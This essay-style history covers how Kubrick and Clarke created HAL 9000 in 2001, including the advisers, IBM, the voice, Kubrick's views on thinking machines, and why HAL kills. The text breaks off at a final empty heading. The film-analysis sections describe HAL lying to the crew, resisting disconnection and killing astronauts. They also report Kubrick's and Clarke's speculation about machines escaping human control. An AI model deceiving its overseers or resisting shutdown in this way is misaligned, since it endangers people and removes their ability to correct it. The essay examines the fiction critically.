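# Stanley Kubrick, HAL 9000 and thinking machines

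## How Kubrick and Clarke created HAL

The American director Stanley Kubrick made the 1968 science fiction film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which he wrote with the British author Arthur C. Clarke. Much of it takes place aboard the Discovery, a spaceship that is carrying five astronauts to Jupiter and is run by a talking computer, HAL 9000. HAL arranges the astronauts' meals, plays chess with them and later kills four of them. People who write about the dangers of AI still cite HAL, some as a warning and others as an example of how films mislead the public.

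The film explains very little about HAL, and Kubrick and Clarke later gave different explanations. It therefore matters which of them made each decision, and how much they took from the scientists and companies they consulted. Surviving letters and memos answer some of these questions, but some popular stories about HAL's origins are supported by much less evidence.

### Kubrick before 2001

Kubrick grew up in the Bronx, the son of a doctor who taught him chess at twelve and gave him a camera at thirteen. He left high school in 1945 with an average of sixty-seven, too low for any college in a year when servicemen were coming home, and *Look* magazine hired him as a photographer at seventeen. In the early 1950s he also made about three dollars a day playing chess in Washington Square. Most of this comes from Jeremy Bernstein, a physicist who played chess with Kubrick during the filming of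 *2001* and profiled him for *The New Yorker* in November 1966. Scraps from the Loft reprints the profile. Kubrick made his first two features largely with money from family and friends. He directed *Spartacus* (1960) for the actor and producer Kirk Douglas, who had the final say, and it is the one film he disowned. Gelmis's *The Film Director as Superstar* describes how Kubrick controlled the writing, producing, directing, editing and even the publicity of his films from then on. *Lolita* (1962) and the nuclear comedy *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) followed, and by then he could get a studio to finance his work without supervising it.

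### From a letter to a film

In late March 1964 Kubrick wrote to Clarke, who was living in Ceylon (now Sri Lanka), about making "the proverbial 'really good' science-fiction movie". Clarke replied on 8 April, and the two met at the Plaza Hotel in New York on 22 April, according to the British Film Institute's account in Cinephilia & Beyond's *We are badly in need of a mad computer expert*. They started from Clarke's short story "The Sentinel", which has no thinking computer in it. In the story, explorers on the Moon find a small pyramid that an alien civilisation left as a kind of alarm, to signal when living beings reached it.

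In an interview with Charlie Kohler for the magazine *Eye*, a few days after the film opened, Kubrick said that he and Clarke had written a prose version of about fifty thousand words before the screenplay, because a screenplay is a poor way to convey mood or anything visual. They spent about a year on it. Both the screenplay and Clarke's novel grew out of this text, which is why they share a plot. But the novel came out in July 1968, three months after the film, and by then Kubrick had been changing the film on his own for a long time. What Clarke wrote about HAL is therefore better evidence of what he thought than of what Kubrick meant.

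Drawing on Kubrick's archive, the film historian Nathan Abrams reports in *What was HAL?* (2017) that MGM accepted the treatment, then titled *Journey Beyond the Stars*, in February 1965, and that the first full screenplay followed in July. Scholars call it the "Athena Screenplay", after the computer's name at the time. Smithsonian Magazine's *2001* adds that the early drafts gave Athena a woman's voice. Shooting began on 29 December 1965 and was over by July 1966, with Kubrick based at MGM's studio in Borehamwood, outside London. The 205 special-effects shots took another year and a half. The budget grew from about $6 million to $10.5 million by the time the film premiered in Washington on 2 April 1968.

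Kubrick kept rewriting the screenplay. A draft of February 1966, "The Other Hal Screenplay", carries Kubrick's and Clarke's names, but Abrams thinks Kubrick wrote most of it alone. It includes a description of HAL that the finished film never states outright: "mentally and emotionally he is a conscious being, capable of pain and pleasure". From November 1967, Kubrick began removing explanation. He dropped the narrator and cut much of the dialogue, leaving, by his own count, less than forty minutes of talk in a film of two hours and nineteen minutes. The audience has to work out the rest from what HAL does and says.

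### What HAL does in the film

Two of the Discovery's five astronauts, David Bowman and Frank Poole, are awake, and the other three are in hibernation. HAL reports that the AE-35 unit, a part of the ship's main antenna, is about to fail. Bowman brings the unit in and finds nothing wrong with it, and mission control reports that, according to an identical computer on Earth, HAL has made a mistake. HAL blames human error. The two men shut themselves in one of the ship's small work pods, where they believe HAL cannot hear them, and agree to disconnect him if the unit works, but HAL reads their lips. When Poole goes outside to put the unit back, HAL uses a pod to kill him, then cuts off life support to the three sleepers and refuses to let Bowman back into the ship. Bowman forces his way in through an emergency airlock and removes HAL's memory, piece by piece. A recorded message then tells him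 that the mission's real purpose, which only HAL had known during the voyage, is to follow up a signal that an alien object on the Moon has sent to Jupiter.

### What the advisers contributed

Kubrick wanted no "deliberately stupid mistakes", as he put it to Kohler, and he consulted widely. Bernstein counted thirty-five artists and designers and more than twenty effects people on the production, besides the scientific advisers. Writers on HAL usually single out two of these advisers, Marvin Minsky and I. J. Good, and one company, IBM.

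Minsky was a founder of AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In Web of Stories' *Advising Stanley Kubrick on 2001*, filmed in January 2011, some forty-five years after the event, he recalls that Kubrick turned up one day to ask about computer graphics. Kubrick was touring the laboratories that had them to see whether he could use them for a good part of the film. He concluded that he could not, and professional animators drew the displays on HAL's screens by hand. Kubrick later invited Minsky to the studio, where Minsky declined a game of chess and the two talked about artificial intelligence. The main question Minsky remembered was whether computers would be able to speak coherently by 2001. Minsky answered that their voices would probably be very good, but he doubted they would understand much of what they were saying.

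Minsky also drew the mechanical hands seen on the film's pods, sketching them on the back of an envelope after Kubrick described a scene to him. "They're exactly the ones he built", Minsky says in *I created part of "2001"* (2011), where he puts his whole involvement at about three days. He claims very little credit for HAL. Kubrick "wouldn't tell me the plot", he explains in *Stanley Kubrick scraps the tetrahedron*, so he knew only that the film would have an intelligent machine in it. Since he did not know that HAL would break down, or why, he can hardly have designed HAL's character.

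Bernstein reported in 1966 that Kubrick asked Minsky whether the things he planned for his computers were likely by 2001, and was pleased to hear that they were. This is hard to reconcile with Minsky's later memory of predicting computers that could speak without understanding, since Kubrick was planning HAL, which does understand. Perhaps Minsky was more hopeful in the 1960s than he later remembered, or perhaps Kubrick passed on only the part of the answer he liked. Bernstein wrote much closer to the event, but he seems to have had the story from Kubrick. Minsky was in the room, but the answer he remembered giving had since proved right, so hindsight may have affected his memory.

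Good's influence on HAL is harder to assess, because people have so often asserted it with little evidence. He was a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on German naval codes during the Second World War. His essay *Speculations concerning the first ultraintelligent machine* (1966) defines an ultra-intelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities. Good argued that because designing machines is one of these activities, such a machine could design even better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. His background and this argument explain why people want to connect him to HAL.

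Accounts of Good's role disagree. Virginia Tech's *In Memoriam* (2009) says he went to Hollywood in 1967 to advise Kubrick, but Kubrick was making the film in England, where Good lived until that summer. The Guardian's *Irving John "Jack" Good* reports that Kubrick called on Good and reasons that he "must have seemed the obvious man", a guess based on the titles of Good's papers. The archivists at Virginia Tech, who hold his papers, write that HAL "presumably owed much" to Good's mind, but cite no document for it.

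Banks (1996), in *A Conversation with I. J. Good*, prints a photograph of Good with Frederick Ordway, one of the film's scientific advisers, at the Borehamwood studio during production. Good was also among the scientists Kubrick had filmed in 1966 for an introduction to *2001*, and he suggested there that computers might have personality traits, as Barnes (2005) reports in *2001 The Secrets of Kubrick's Classic*. Asked about this in 2005, Good stood by it, saying that his Windows 98 computer told lies and that a human who behaved that way would be called neurotic. Kubrick also used Good's term when he told Kohler that the experts largely agreed on "the concept of the ultra-intelligent machine". So Good took part in the production and his idea reached Kubrick by some route, but nothing shows that he contributed to HAL's lines or the breakdown.

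### IBM and the psychotic computer

IBM's help was more practical and is much better documented. BFI's *Stanley Kubrick seeks ‘mad computer expert’* reproduces a memo that Kubrick sent on 22 September 1965 to Roger Caras, the vice-president of his production company. "We are badly in need of a mad computer expert", Kubrick wrote, someone who could stay close to the production and advise on dialogue and jargon. He wanted a person who looked to the future of computers, not a "stick-in-the-mud", and asked whether IBM could lend him someone from its English staff.

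By then IBM was involved. It helped with the electronic newspad, a flat screen that the astronauts use at meals, and supplied equipment such as a typewriter terminal. It also drew up an elaborate design for Athena, which Kubrick rejected. Ordway wrote to Caras that "Stanley emphasizes hard-ware, hardware, hardware". Kubrick wanted a computer room less complex than IBM's proposal, with input and output devices that the actors could use in action scenes.

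After the plot changed, Kubrick began to worry about IBM's reaction. On 31 August 1966, in another memo that the BFI quotes, he asked Caras whether IBM knew how central a "psychotic computer" was to the story. He did not want to get anyone into trouble or leave IBM feeling swindled. Caras replied that he had explained the new script to IBM some time before. To be certain, he had just telephoned the company's director of public relations, C. C. Hollister, and told him plainly that HAL causes human deaths. IBM had no objection so long as the film did not connect its name with the equipment failure. io9's *Stanley Kubrick worried the psychotic HAL 9000 would offend IBM* adds that the company was content with a credit as one adviser among many.

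Abrams repeats a harsher version of the story, in which IBM demanded that Kubrick remove all its logos from the Discovery's instrument panels and advised its employees not to see the film. The letters Abrams quotes contain no such demand, and Cinephilia & Beyond notes that the IBM logo appears briefly in the finished film. In August 1966, IBM asked only not to be associated with the failure, though it may well have hardened its position later.

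### Is HAL one letter away from IBM?

Moving each letter of HAL one place forward in the alphabet gives IBM. Kubrick raised this himself in the Kohler interview, as an example of how bewildering interpretation can be. A cryptographer who had seen the film had pointed it out to him. Kubrick called it "pure coincidence", an almost inconceivable one, and said the name came from "heuristic" and "algorithmic", which he described as the two methods of computer programming. An algorithm is a fixed procedure that leads to a result step by step, and a heuristic is a rule of thumb that usually works. Clarke's novel gives the same derivation, and the BFI reports that Clarke denied that the name came from IBM as strenuously as Kubrick did.

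Abrams does not believe them. He treats the denial as typical Kubrick misdirection and cites another writer, Leonard Wheat, who put the odds against a coincidence at 8,788 to 1. That is half the number of possible three-letter strings (26 × 26 × 26 = 17,576), presumably because a shift in either direction would count. The figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it treats every string as equally likely. Kubrick needed one that worked as a first name, as Hal does, and could pass for a technical abbreviation, and few strings do both. Wheat also calculated the odds for IBM and a one-place shift after someone had noticed the match. A link to some other company, or by some other simple rule, would have seemed just as uncanny.

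The timing gives the suspicion some support. The computer was still called Athena in July 1965 and was Hal by February 1966, so the name changed while IBM was advising the production. But the memo of August 1966 counts against it. If Kubrick had hidden an insult to IBM in the name of his murderous computer, he would have had little reason to express concern for the company's feelings in a private note to his own vice-president, unless he was being very devious. Abrams concedes that nobody will ever know for certain, but on the evidence so far, coincidence is more likely.

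### The scientists who never appeared

Kubrick originally planned to open *2001* with a black-and-white prologue of about ten minutes in which real scientists would talk about life in the universe. His long-time assistant Anthony Frewin told Barnes that science fiction in the cinema in 1965 meant Flash Gordon and bug-eyed monsters, and that Kubrick wanted the prologue because he feared audiences would take a film about extraterrestrial life for more of the same. Hunt (2006) recounts in *Are We Alone?* that Kubrick therefore sent Caras around the world with a 35mm camera. Caras's twenty-one subjects included the anthropologist Margaret Mead, the writer Isaac Asimov and the astronomer Bernard Lovell. Carl Sagan asked for editorial control and a share of the takings, and did not take part.

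Several of them talked about machines as well as aliens. A 1970 book on the making of the film printed some of the transcripts, which Scraps from the Loft reproduces. Gerald Feinberg, a physicist at Columbia University, thought electronic machines had a great advantage over brains because signals travel through them so much faster. He thought it would be hard to decide when a machine is conscious. He did not expect such machines to decide that humans were unnecessary, because he believed even a superintelligent machine would have only the motives people gave it. He also supposed that machines' mental diseases might be easier to treat than people's, perhaps with one computer acting as psychiatrist to another. Frederick Durant of the Smithsonian Institution could imagine engineers giving machines emotions if these proved useful, and he reasoned that a machine able to feel pain and pleasure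 might become upset or neurotic, as people do.

These remarks closely resemble HAL, but the character may well have influenced the interviews rather than the other way round. Caras filmed them in 1966, when Kubrick was already worrying about his "psychotic computer". Two men who came to talk about space both discussed mental illness in machines, probably because the interviewer asked about it. The interviews also show that expert opinion was less settled than Kubrick suggested to Kohler. The physicist Freeman Dyson did not believe that anyone could build something like a human mind from existing types of electronics. He expected machine intelligence, if it came, to use biological materials and to look more like a living organism than a computer.

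Frewin and Kubrick gave different reasons for cutting the prologue. Frewin said the film kept growing until there was no room for it. Kubrick said he decided after the first screening for MGM's executives, in Culver City, that it was a bad way to open the film, and cut it at once. Both accounts could be true. Kubrick was also removing the narration in those months, so he had evidently turned against explanation in general. The footage has since disappeared. Frewin searched for it without success, but he found four binders of typed transcripts, which he published in *Are We Alone* (2018, first published in 2005).

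### The eye and the voice

HAL has no body on screen. Criterion's *Remembering Two of Kubrick's Key Collaborators* describes a glowing red orb with a tiny yellow dot at its centre, which never moves yet seems to be everywhere. Kubrick had asked IBM for something very different, a room full of hardware. The film sometimes shows HAL's view through this lens, wide and curved at the edges, and the most important of these shots is the silent one of two men's lips. Apart from these shots, the eye reveals nothing about HAL, so the character depends on the voice alone, without the face or walk that an actor playing a robot could use.

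Kubrick took a long time to find HAL's voice. "Maybe it ought to sound like Jackie Mason", he told Bernstein, referring to the New York comedian. When Bernstein visited the set in March 1966, Kubrick was reading HAL's part himself and asking Keir Dullea, who played Bowman, what he wanted for breakfast. For the serious scenes, he had hired an English actor to give the cast their cues, and he planned to dub in an American later. The American was Martin Balsam, who had recently won an Academy Award. The New York Times' *The Story of a Voice* (2018) reports that Balsam recorded the part in a realistic, human manner and, according to his son, cried during the scene in which Bowman removes HAL's memory.

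Kubrick then changed his mind about Balsam, who, he explained in 1969, "just sounded a little bit too colloquially American". He turned to Douglas Rain, a Canadian stage actor whose voice he knew from *Universe*, a 1960 documentary about astronomy. He had already hired Rain to read the film's narration, which he was about to drop. In a letter to a colleague, Kubrick praised the voice as interesting without being patronising, intimidating or "overly dramatic or actorish". He also said he wanted a "bland mid-Atlantic accent". Rain's accent was Standard Canadian English, which worked just as well. The linguist Jack Chambers points out that listeners cannot tell a speaker's region from its vowels, so HAL seems to come from nowhere in particular.

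Kubrick and Douglas Rain, the actor who voiced HAL, met at Borehamwood in December 1967, almost a year and a half after the other actors had finished. Rain had not seen any of the film. He recorded the whole part in ten hours over two days, while Kubrick sat three feet away, explaining the scenes and reading everyone else's lines. Kubrick gave him few directions, among them "A little more concerned" and a request to try a line "closer and more depressed". For the scene in which HAL loses its mind, Kubrick used the first take of Rain singing "Daisy Bell", after having him perform it nearly fifty times, at different pitches and uneven tempos, in a monotone, and once just humming.

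## What Kubrick said about thinking machines

Kubrick disliked explaining *2001*, but he talked readily about computers. In interviews published between April 1968 and 1970, he said that machines more intelligent than people were coming, that they would have feelings, and that in the distant future they might find they could do without humanity. Much of what he said concerned the real world rather than the plot, so the interviews are a better guide to his opinions than HAL's behavior in the film. But he seldom argued for his views at length, and he often relied on experts he did not name. His interest in machines that escape human control began with the nuclear bomb.

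### The Doomsday Machine and luck

In *Dr. Strangelove*, a deranged American general sends his bombers to attack the Soviet Union. While trying to stop them, the president learns that the Soviets have built a Doomsday Machine, a set of computer-controlled bombs that will destroy all life on the Earth's surface if anyone attacks their country. Any attempt to disarm it also triggers it. Dr. Strangelove, the president's scientific adviser, explains that a threat deters an enemy only if he believes it. An enemy may doubt that any human being would give such an order, so the designers took the decision away from human beings. But the Soviets had not yet announced the machine, so it deterred nobody, and one bomber gets through. The computers have no minds of their own and do exactly what their designers intended.

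Kubrick had planned a serious film about accidental war. He told Gelmis he kept throwing out ideas because people would laugh at them, until he realised these were the most truthful ones. He described his reading on the subject in a taped conversation with Jeremy Bernstein, which a blog published in 2017 as *Transcript of Kubrick interview with Jeremy Bernstein 11-27-66*. The work of nuclear strategists such as Herman Kahn reassured him at first because so much thought had gone into it. Then he noticed that every line of reasoning led to a paradox. When Bernstein asked what hope that left, Kubrick said it was "basically just luck".

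He also thought the danger was growing. He told Bernstein that people respond to direct experience and that the bomb was an abstraction to most of them, so each year without a war made them feel safer. Governments could take precautions against the accidents they had imagined, but he doubted that anyone could imagine enough of them. The strategists' scenarios did not seem real to him, because they left out the confusion that might make a leader panic and abandon a carefully planned response. His one practical suggestion was that each superpower should let the other's observers into key places, where they could confirm at once whether a nuclear war had really started. He made no comparable suggestion about thinking machines.

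The date of this tape is uncertain. The transcript and Hunt and Ulivieri's bibliography, *Stanley Kubrick's Interviews*, both give 27 November 1966, but Bernstein's *New Yorker* profile had already come out on 12 November. Brain Pickings' *November 27, 1965* (2013) puts the recording a year earlier, and two details on the tape support this. Kubrick mentions the lights going out in New York, which happened on 9 November 1965. He also says his daughter Vivian is five, whereas he told Gelmis that she was six when she acted in *2001*, and he had finished with the actors by the summer of 1966. But he also says he has already shot about eighty thousand feet of film, which is odd for November 1965 if shooting began only at the end of December. The tape has several breaks, so it may combine more than one conversation.

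### Weapons, tools and children

Kubrick told Bernstein that the script of *2001* contrasted the use of nuclear energy in giant bombs orbiting the Earth with its use in a spaceship capable of great things. The film opens millions of years earlier, among ape-men. One of them touches a black slab left by aliens, then picks up a bone and discovers he can use it as a club. He kills an animal for food and later a rival at a water-hole. When he throws the bone into the air, the film cuts to a spacecraft in orbit.

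William Kloman asked Kubrick about the cut from the bone to the spacecraft in a *New York Times* interview, *In 2001, Will Love Be a Seven-letter Word?* (14 April 1968). Kubrick replied that the difference between the two was not enormous "on an emotional level". He said that man's whole brain had developed from using what he called the weapon-tool, and that all technology had grown out of its discovery. He considered this "simply an observable fact" but gave no evidence for it, and an ape-man could just as well have started with a stick for digging up roots. If Kubrick was right, computers also grew out of the discovery of a weapon, though he did not say this about HAL.

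Kloman then asked whether people had learned to love their weapons, as the subtitle of *Dr. Strangelove* suggests. Kubrick broadened the question to all of man's machines, "which are his children". He said people had a deep emotional relationship with them, and gave the smell of a Nikon camera and the feel of an Italian sports car as examples. He thought society was already becoming partly biological and partly mechanical. Unlike a camera, which cannot return this affection, HAL had emotions of his own.

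Kubrick gave Kloman a practical explanation for this. He said most advanced computer technologists thought that computers more intelligent than men might have emotions, since emotions could be "a useful short-cut to forming attitudes". He did not elaborate, but a frightened animal avoids a threat without first working out everything that might happen, and a machine that had to act quickly on incomplete information might need something similar. On this view, engineers would give a machine emotions to help it think, not just to make it pleasant company.

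Kloman also asked whether people were becoming more like computers. "I don't think they do, unfortunately", Kubrick answered. He said people still had the instincts they had started with four million years ago, and now had the means to destroy life on Earth. He described the problem as moral and spiritual, perhaps even evolutionary, and called technical solutions "first aid". He did not expect better engineering to save people from their other inventions, which may be why he said so little about controlling intelligent machines.

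### Machines as a stage of evolution

Kubrick developed the evolutionary idea most fully in Eric Norden's Playboy interview (September 1968), where he applied it to aliens. He said there are about a hundred billion stars in the galaxy, and about as many galaxies. Given a suitable planet and a few billion years of chance chemical reactions, life will almost certainly emerge, and some of it will become intelligent. Since the Sun is not an old star, he reasoned, some civilisations must be hundreds of thousands of years ahead of humanity. He thought biological bodies were only fragile shells for the mind, and that these species may therefore have turned into "immortal machine entities", and eventually into beings of pure energy and spirit. They would seem all-knowing and all-powerful to humans, and Kubrick called this a scientific definition of God.

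In April Kubrick had given Kloman a shorter version, in which a species becomes part animal and part machine, then all machine, then perhaps pure energy. The weak step in both versions is the move from bodies to machines. If life begins as easily as Kubrick assumed, the number of stars makes older civilisations plausible, but it isn't evidence of what they would choose to become.

He clearly found the change attractive. He told Kloman that human myths express an awareness of the "perfection of the non-biological condition". He also thought a lot about death. In the part of the *Playboy* interview that appears in Flashbak's *Stanley Kubrick On Life, Death And God's Ferret Of Fear*, he attributes his refusal to fly to an awareness of mortality, and says that this awareness causes more mental illness than psychiatrists suspect.

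Kubrick was fairly relaxed about how superior beings would treat people. He told Playboy that he would hardly rush to crush an ant that wrote him a message in the sand, and that visitors who could cross light-years of space would not come for Earth's gold or oil. But he also said that the motives of such beings would be as alien as their intelligence. This weakens his reassurance, because beings with unknown motives could be dangerous even if they did not need oil. Kubrick seems to have seen the difficulty, because he went on to quote Freeman Dyson's warning that intelligence might be "a cancer of purposeless technological exploitation" spreading across the galaxy.

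In his best-known remark about machines on Earth, from the same interview, Kubrick supposed it was "not inconceivable" that a "semisentient robot-computer subculture" might evolve in the distant future and one day decide that it "no longer needed man". He hedged this far more than most of his forecasts, which Open Culture's *In 1968, Stanley Kubrick Makes Predictions for 2001* (2014) collects. For example, he expected freezing the dead to become a major industry within ten years and recommended it to investors. He also thought that a machine connected to the brain might teach someone fluent German in twenty minutes. He did not say what the robots would do after reaching their decision, and they might kill people or just leave them alone. Either way, the danger differs from that of the Doomsday Machine, which carries out a human plan to the letter, because these machines would make their own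 plans.

Kubrick was more cheerful about automation. He told Kohler that the human brain had evolved to filter out experiences with no survival value, producing "man the worker". As computers took over more of the work, people would have time for experiences that enhanced perception, including drugs, and what looked irresponsible in 1968 might later seem socially useful. He apparently did not connect this with his other prediction, although a society that has handed its work to computers is the kind they might stop needing.

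The critic Paul Schrader, who later wrote *Taxi Driver*, thought the *Playboy* interview confirmed his worst suspicions about *2001* and described Kubrick as a contender for the title of "leading pop metaphysician". This was unkind, but Kubrick did like striking theories. He told Norden that the evidence proved flying saucers were "up there". He told Kloman that pulsars, the regular radio signals that astronomers had recently detected, pointed to highly advanced civilisations. The signals turned out to come from spinning neutron stars. He may also have overstated how far experts agreed with him about computers.

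### Did the experts agree?

Kubrick made this claim in several forms. He told Kohler, in an interview published in August 1968, that he had found "a prevailing consensus among the computer experts" about the ultra-intelligent machine, but he did not say whether they agreed that it was possible or that it would exist by 2001. He told Kloman that emotions *might* be part of such a computer's equipment. By the time of his conversations and letters with Gelmis (1968–69, published as a book chapter in 1970), he was saying that most advanced theorists thought emotions were inevitable, and that any computer more intelligent than man and able to learn from experience would develop fear, love, hate and envy.

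Clarke's essay *The Mind of the Machine* (1968), which *Playboy* published three months after Norden's interview, offers a way to test the claim because Clarke named his experts. He argued that the brain is itself a machine, and that even if it differs fundamentally from anything non-living, other devices might still surpass it, as aeroplanes outfly birds without resembling them. Like Good, he expected an intelligence explosion, with new generations of machines perhaps only a few months apart. In support he quoted Minsky, who thought it unreasonable to expect machines to become nearly as intelligent as people and then stop, and Good, who called the first ultra-intelligent machine the last invention that people need to make. He also quoted a statement from a book Frederick Ordway co-wrote, that computers can think "in every sense of the word". All three men had been involved in *2001*, so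 their agreement is not independent support for Kubrick.

The one sceptic Clarke named was Oliver Selfridge of MIT, who had remarked that only a "rabid fringe" believed computers were already thinking. Clarke accepted this for the 1960s but replied that the fringe would be right in the long run. Selfridge was talking about existing machines, so his remark does not contradict what Kubrick said about future ones. Clarke named no one who thought intelligent machines were impossible, although Dyson, for one, had expressed serious doubts about electronic minds in his interview for Kubrick's prologue. Clarke said that some people would reject the idea for "obvious psychological reasons", and he did not answer their arguments.

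In a long article on *2001* written that July and published in *Cinema*, Oberbeck (1968) quotes several other forecasts. Donald Michael, a writer on automation, expected machines to do original thinking within two decades, about as well as middle-level employees. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener predicted that in around thirty years computers would probably match or surpass *some* of the most human intellectual abilities. Oberbeck doubted that a computer as advanced as HAL would exist by 2001. These forecasts support Kubrick on the direction of progress, though less on its speed. None of them mentions love or envy. Among the people Kubrick consulted, Frederick Durant came closest to his view on emotions, saying in the prologue interviews that engineers might give machines emotions if these proved useful. Kubrick said the same to Kloman, but he went much further with Gelmis, describing machine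 emotions as inevitable.

Clarke thought harder than Kubrick about what would follow. Good had written that building an ultra-intelligent machine would be playing with fire, and that fire had once helped people keep the other animals at bay. Clarke replied that this time people might be the other animals. He also noticed that Minsky had wondered whether people could keep control of such machines "assuming that we would want to", and that hardly any study had addressed the question. Even so, Clarke settles in his essay on a peaceful future in which perhaps a million people wander a planet mostly returned to wilderness, while the machines pursue their own culture in the sea or in orbit. He compared the humans to the Amish, who live contentedly within a more complex society. His main advice was to educate everyone, so that nobody would be bored.

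Kubrick told Gelmis that *2001* was meant to make people think about sharing a planet with machines that had human intelligence and human "emotional potentialities". He said such a world was coming soon and that these machines might become as incomprehensible as people and have nervous breakdowns, as HAL did. But he proposed no test, limit or off switch for them.

### When a machine deserves consideration

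When asked about the affection audiences felt for HAL, Kubrick wondered "at what point machine intelligence deserves the same consideration as biological intelligence". The literary critic Richard Poirier (1974) quoted this reply in *Partisan Review* and called it "nice, open, brave". Kubrick suggested that a computer that learned from experience, and had more information than any number of human geniuses, would soon be beyond human understanding. People might then ask in what way its intelligence was "any less sacrosanct" than their own, and they might not find the answer flattering.

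Poirier gave no source, and where Kubrick first said this is uncertain. Kubrick was answering a question about audiences' reactions to HAL, so he must have said it between 1968, when the film opened, and 1974, when Poirier's article appeared. Hunt and Ulivieri list about thirty-five interviews, articles and letters for 1968 to 1973 alone.

The argument has a gap. If nobody can understand a machine, that is a good reason to be careful with it, but not obviously a reason to consider its interests, and it may not have any. Many people would say that a being's interests count because it can suffer, however intelligent it is. Kubrick believed that advanced computers would have emotions and could have argued from that, but in this passage he relied on intelligence alone. His challenge is still awkward for anyone who thinks humans matter more than other animals because they are more intelligent,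 since the same reasoning would put a sufficiently intelligent machine above humans.

He suggested a different standard when he discussed *A Clockwork Orange* (1971), in which a government conditions a violent young man so that he can no longer do wrong. In a 1972 *Sight and Sound* interview reproduced by Archivio Kubrick, he said that man must be able to choose between good and evil, even if he chooses evil, and that without this choice he becomes "something less than human". Kubrick was talking about people, but if the same standard applied to machines, a machine built to be incapable of disobedience would fail it, while one that could decide it no longer needed man might meet it.

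### The A.I. project

Kubrick returned to these questions in a film he did not live to make. It grew out of "Supertoys Last All Summer Long", a short story by the British writer Brian Aldiss about an android boy named David who wants his mother to love him. Kurzweil (2001), in *Spielberg catches Kubrick's baton*, says Kubrick developed his ideas for more than ten years and filled notebooks with them, but did not write a screenplay.

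He did hire other writers, among them the novelist Ian Watson. Watson recalls in *Plumbing Stanley Kubrick* that at their first meeting, about three years after *Full Metal Jacket* (1987), Kubrick gave him a copy of *Pinocchio* and Hans Moravec's *Mind Children*. The film was to be a robot version of *Pinocchio*, told as a series of adventures. Moravec, a roboticist, argued in his book that intelligent machines would be humanity's descendants and would eventually replace it, a prospect he welcomed. Kubrick had called machines man's children twenty years earlier, which helps explain why the book appealed to him. It is a strange companion to *Pinocchio*, though, because the puppet longs to become a real boy and Moravec thought people had good reason to become machines.

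After Kubrick died in March 1999, Steven Spielberg took over the project and released *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* in 2001. Early in the film, a scientist proposes building a robot child that can love, and a colleague asks what responsibility a person would have towards a robot that loved them. The company builds David, and a couple whose own son is gravely ill take him home. After his new mother reads him a fixed sequence of words, he loves her permanently. The New York Review of Books described this love as "an involuntary emotional imprinting", as cold as any other software, with no sign that it would ever deepen. That is a reason to doubt that it is love, but it also means that David can never get over losing her. When the couple's son recovers and comes home, the mother abandons David in a forest with a talking teddy bear, which is especially cruel if he feels anything.

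The film returns to David's moral status when he is captured and taken to a fair where people destroy robots for entertainment. The crowd has enjoyed watching the other robots die, but when David begs for his life, they turn on the organiser. They know no more about his inner life than about the other robots', but he moves them because he looks and sounds like a child.

Many viewers blame Spielberg for the sentimental ending, in which intelligent machines, long after humans have died out, revive David and bring back his mother for a single day. impofthepossible, in *Love Machine*, points out that this sequence was already in the treatment that Aldiss and Watson wrote for Kubrick. The idea may still have been theirs rather than Kubrick's, but he had imagined something like these machines in 1968. He told Norden that machines might stop needing people. The machines in the film no longer need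 them, but they are curious about them and kind to David.

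## Why HAL kills, and whether it feels

Kubrick explained HAL's killings in one sentence after the film opened, and Clarke gave a different reason in his novel. Viewers also disagree about whether HAL has feelings or only talks as if he does. Both disputes depend on exactly what HAL says and when.

### The scenes in order

HAL first speaks at length in a television interview, where he tells the interviewer, Mr Amer, that no 9000 computer has ever "made a mistake or distorted information". He is already keeping the mission's purpose from Bowman and Poole, who take part in the same interview, so the claim about distorting information is doubtful.

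Later HAL admires Bowman's sketches of the sleeping astronauts and asks whether Bowman is having second thoughts about the mission. He brings up rumours of something dug up on the Moon, the tight security, and the three men who came aboard already asleep after months of separate training. Bowman guesses that HAL is preparing a psychology report on the crew. HAL agrees, apologises, and then announces that the AE-35 unit is about to fail. The blog HAL 9000 (2017), by a fan building a replica of the computer, lists HAL's lines with their timings, which show ten seconds between his answer to Bowman and his report of the fault.

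When Bowman's tests find nothing wrong with the unit, HAL calls this puzzling and suggests putting it back and letting it fail, which would briefly cut the ship off from Earth. After HAL's twin on Earth contradicts him, he says the discrepancy "can only be attributable to human error". In the pod, Poole points out that HAL controls every part of the ship, so they would have to disconnect him if he were malfunctioning. Bowman is not sure what HAL would think about that. HAL learns of their discussion by reading their lips.

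After HAL has killed Poole, Bowman asks him what happened, and HAL lies that he doesn't have enough information. He then kills the three hibernating crew members without a word, and only a screen message, "Life functions terminated", announces their deaths. When Bowman asks him to open the pod bay doors, HAL gives two reasons for refusing: the mission is "too important for me to allow you to jeopardize it", and he knows that Bowman and Poole planned to disconnect him, which he cannot allow.

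As Bowman removes HAL's memory, HAL admits to "some very poor decisions recently". Bowman hears the recording only after HAL has stopped speaking, and learns from it what only HAL had known.

### A machine that could not be wrong

When Kohler asked about HAL's rebellion in April 1968, Kubrick said he did not like to interpret the story and began talking about the letters of HAL's name. But he told Gelmis that HAL had an "acute emotional crisis" because he could not accept evidence that he was fallible.

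The fallibility explanation requires only that HAL make one ordinary mistake. He is confident because his record is perfect, but then an identical computer disagrees with him. He can't dismiss his twin as inferior, so he blames people. This preserves his belief in himself, so when Bowman and Poole plan to disconnect the ship's computer over an error he is sure he did not make, he sees them as a danger to the mission.

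HAL's mistake is easy to explain. *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (Dennett and Stork, 2020) reprints an essay in which the philosopher Daniel Dennett considers HAL's supposed infallibility the weakest point in Clarke's story. Heuristics skip some possibilities, so a computer that relies on them must sometimes be wrong. Dennett quotes Alan Turing's 1946 remark that a machine "expected to be infallible" cannot also be intelligent. He means this as a criticism, but it supports Kubrick's explanation, because HAL was bound to make a mistake eventually and had apparently learned to think he never would.

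This trait is even plainer in an early draft of the screenplay, reproduced in The Script Savant's *2001 A Space Odyssey*, with pages dated November and December 1965. In it, HAL predicts three times that the same antenna part will fail. When Bowman objects that the tests show nothing wrong, HAL replies that he is "incapable of being wrong". Mission control says that other new 9000 computers have fixated on a single detail in this way, and compares it to neurotic behaviour in people.

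Kubrick's explanation does not account for everything. HAL questions Bowman about the mission before anyone has doubted him, and the explanation gives the secret revealed at the end no part in his breakdown. It is also not obvious why he would kill three sleeping men who have never heard of the mistake. His admission of "poor decisions" is a smaller problem for the explanation, because he is pleading for his life and still does not say he was wrong about the AE-35 unit.

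### The order to conceal

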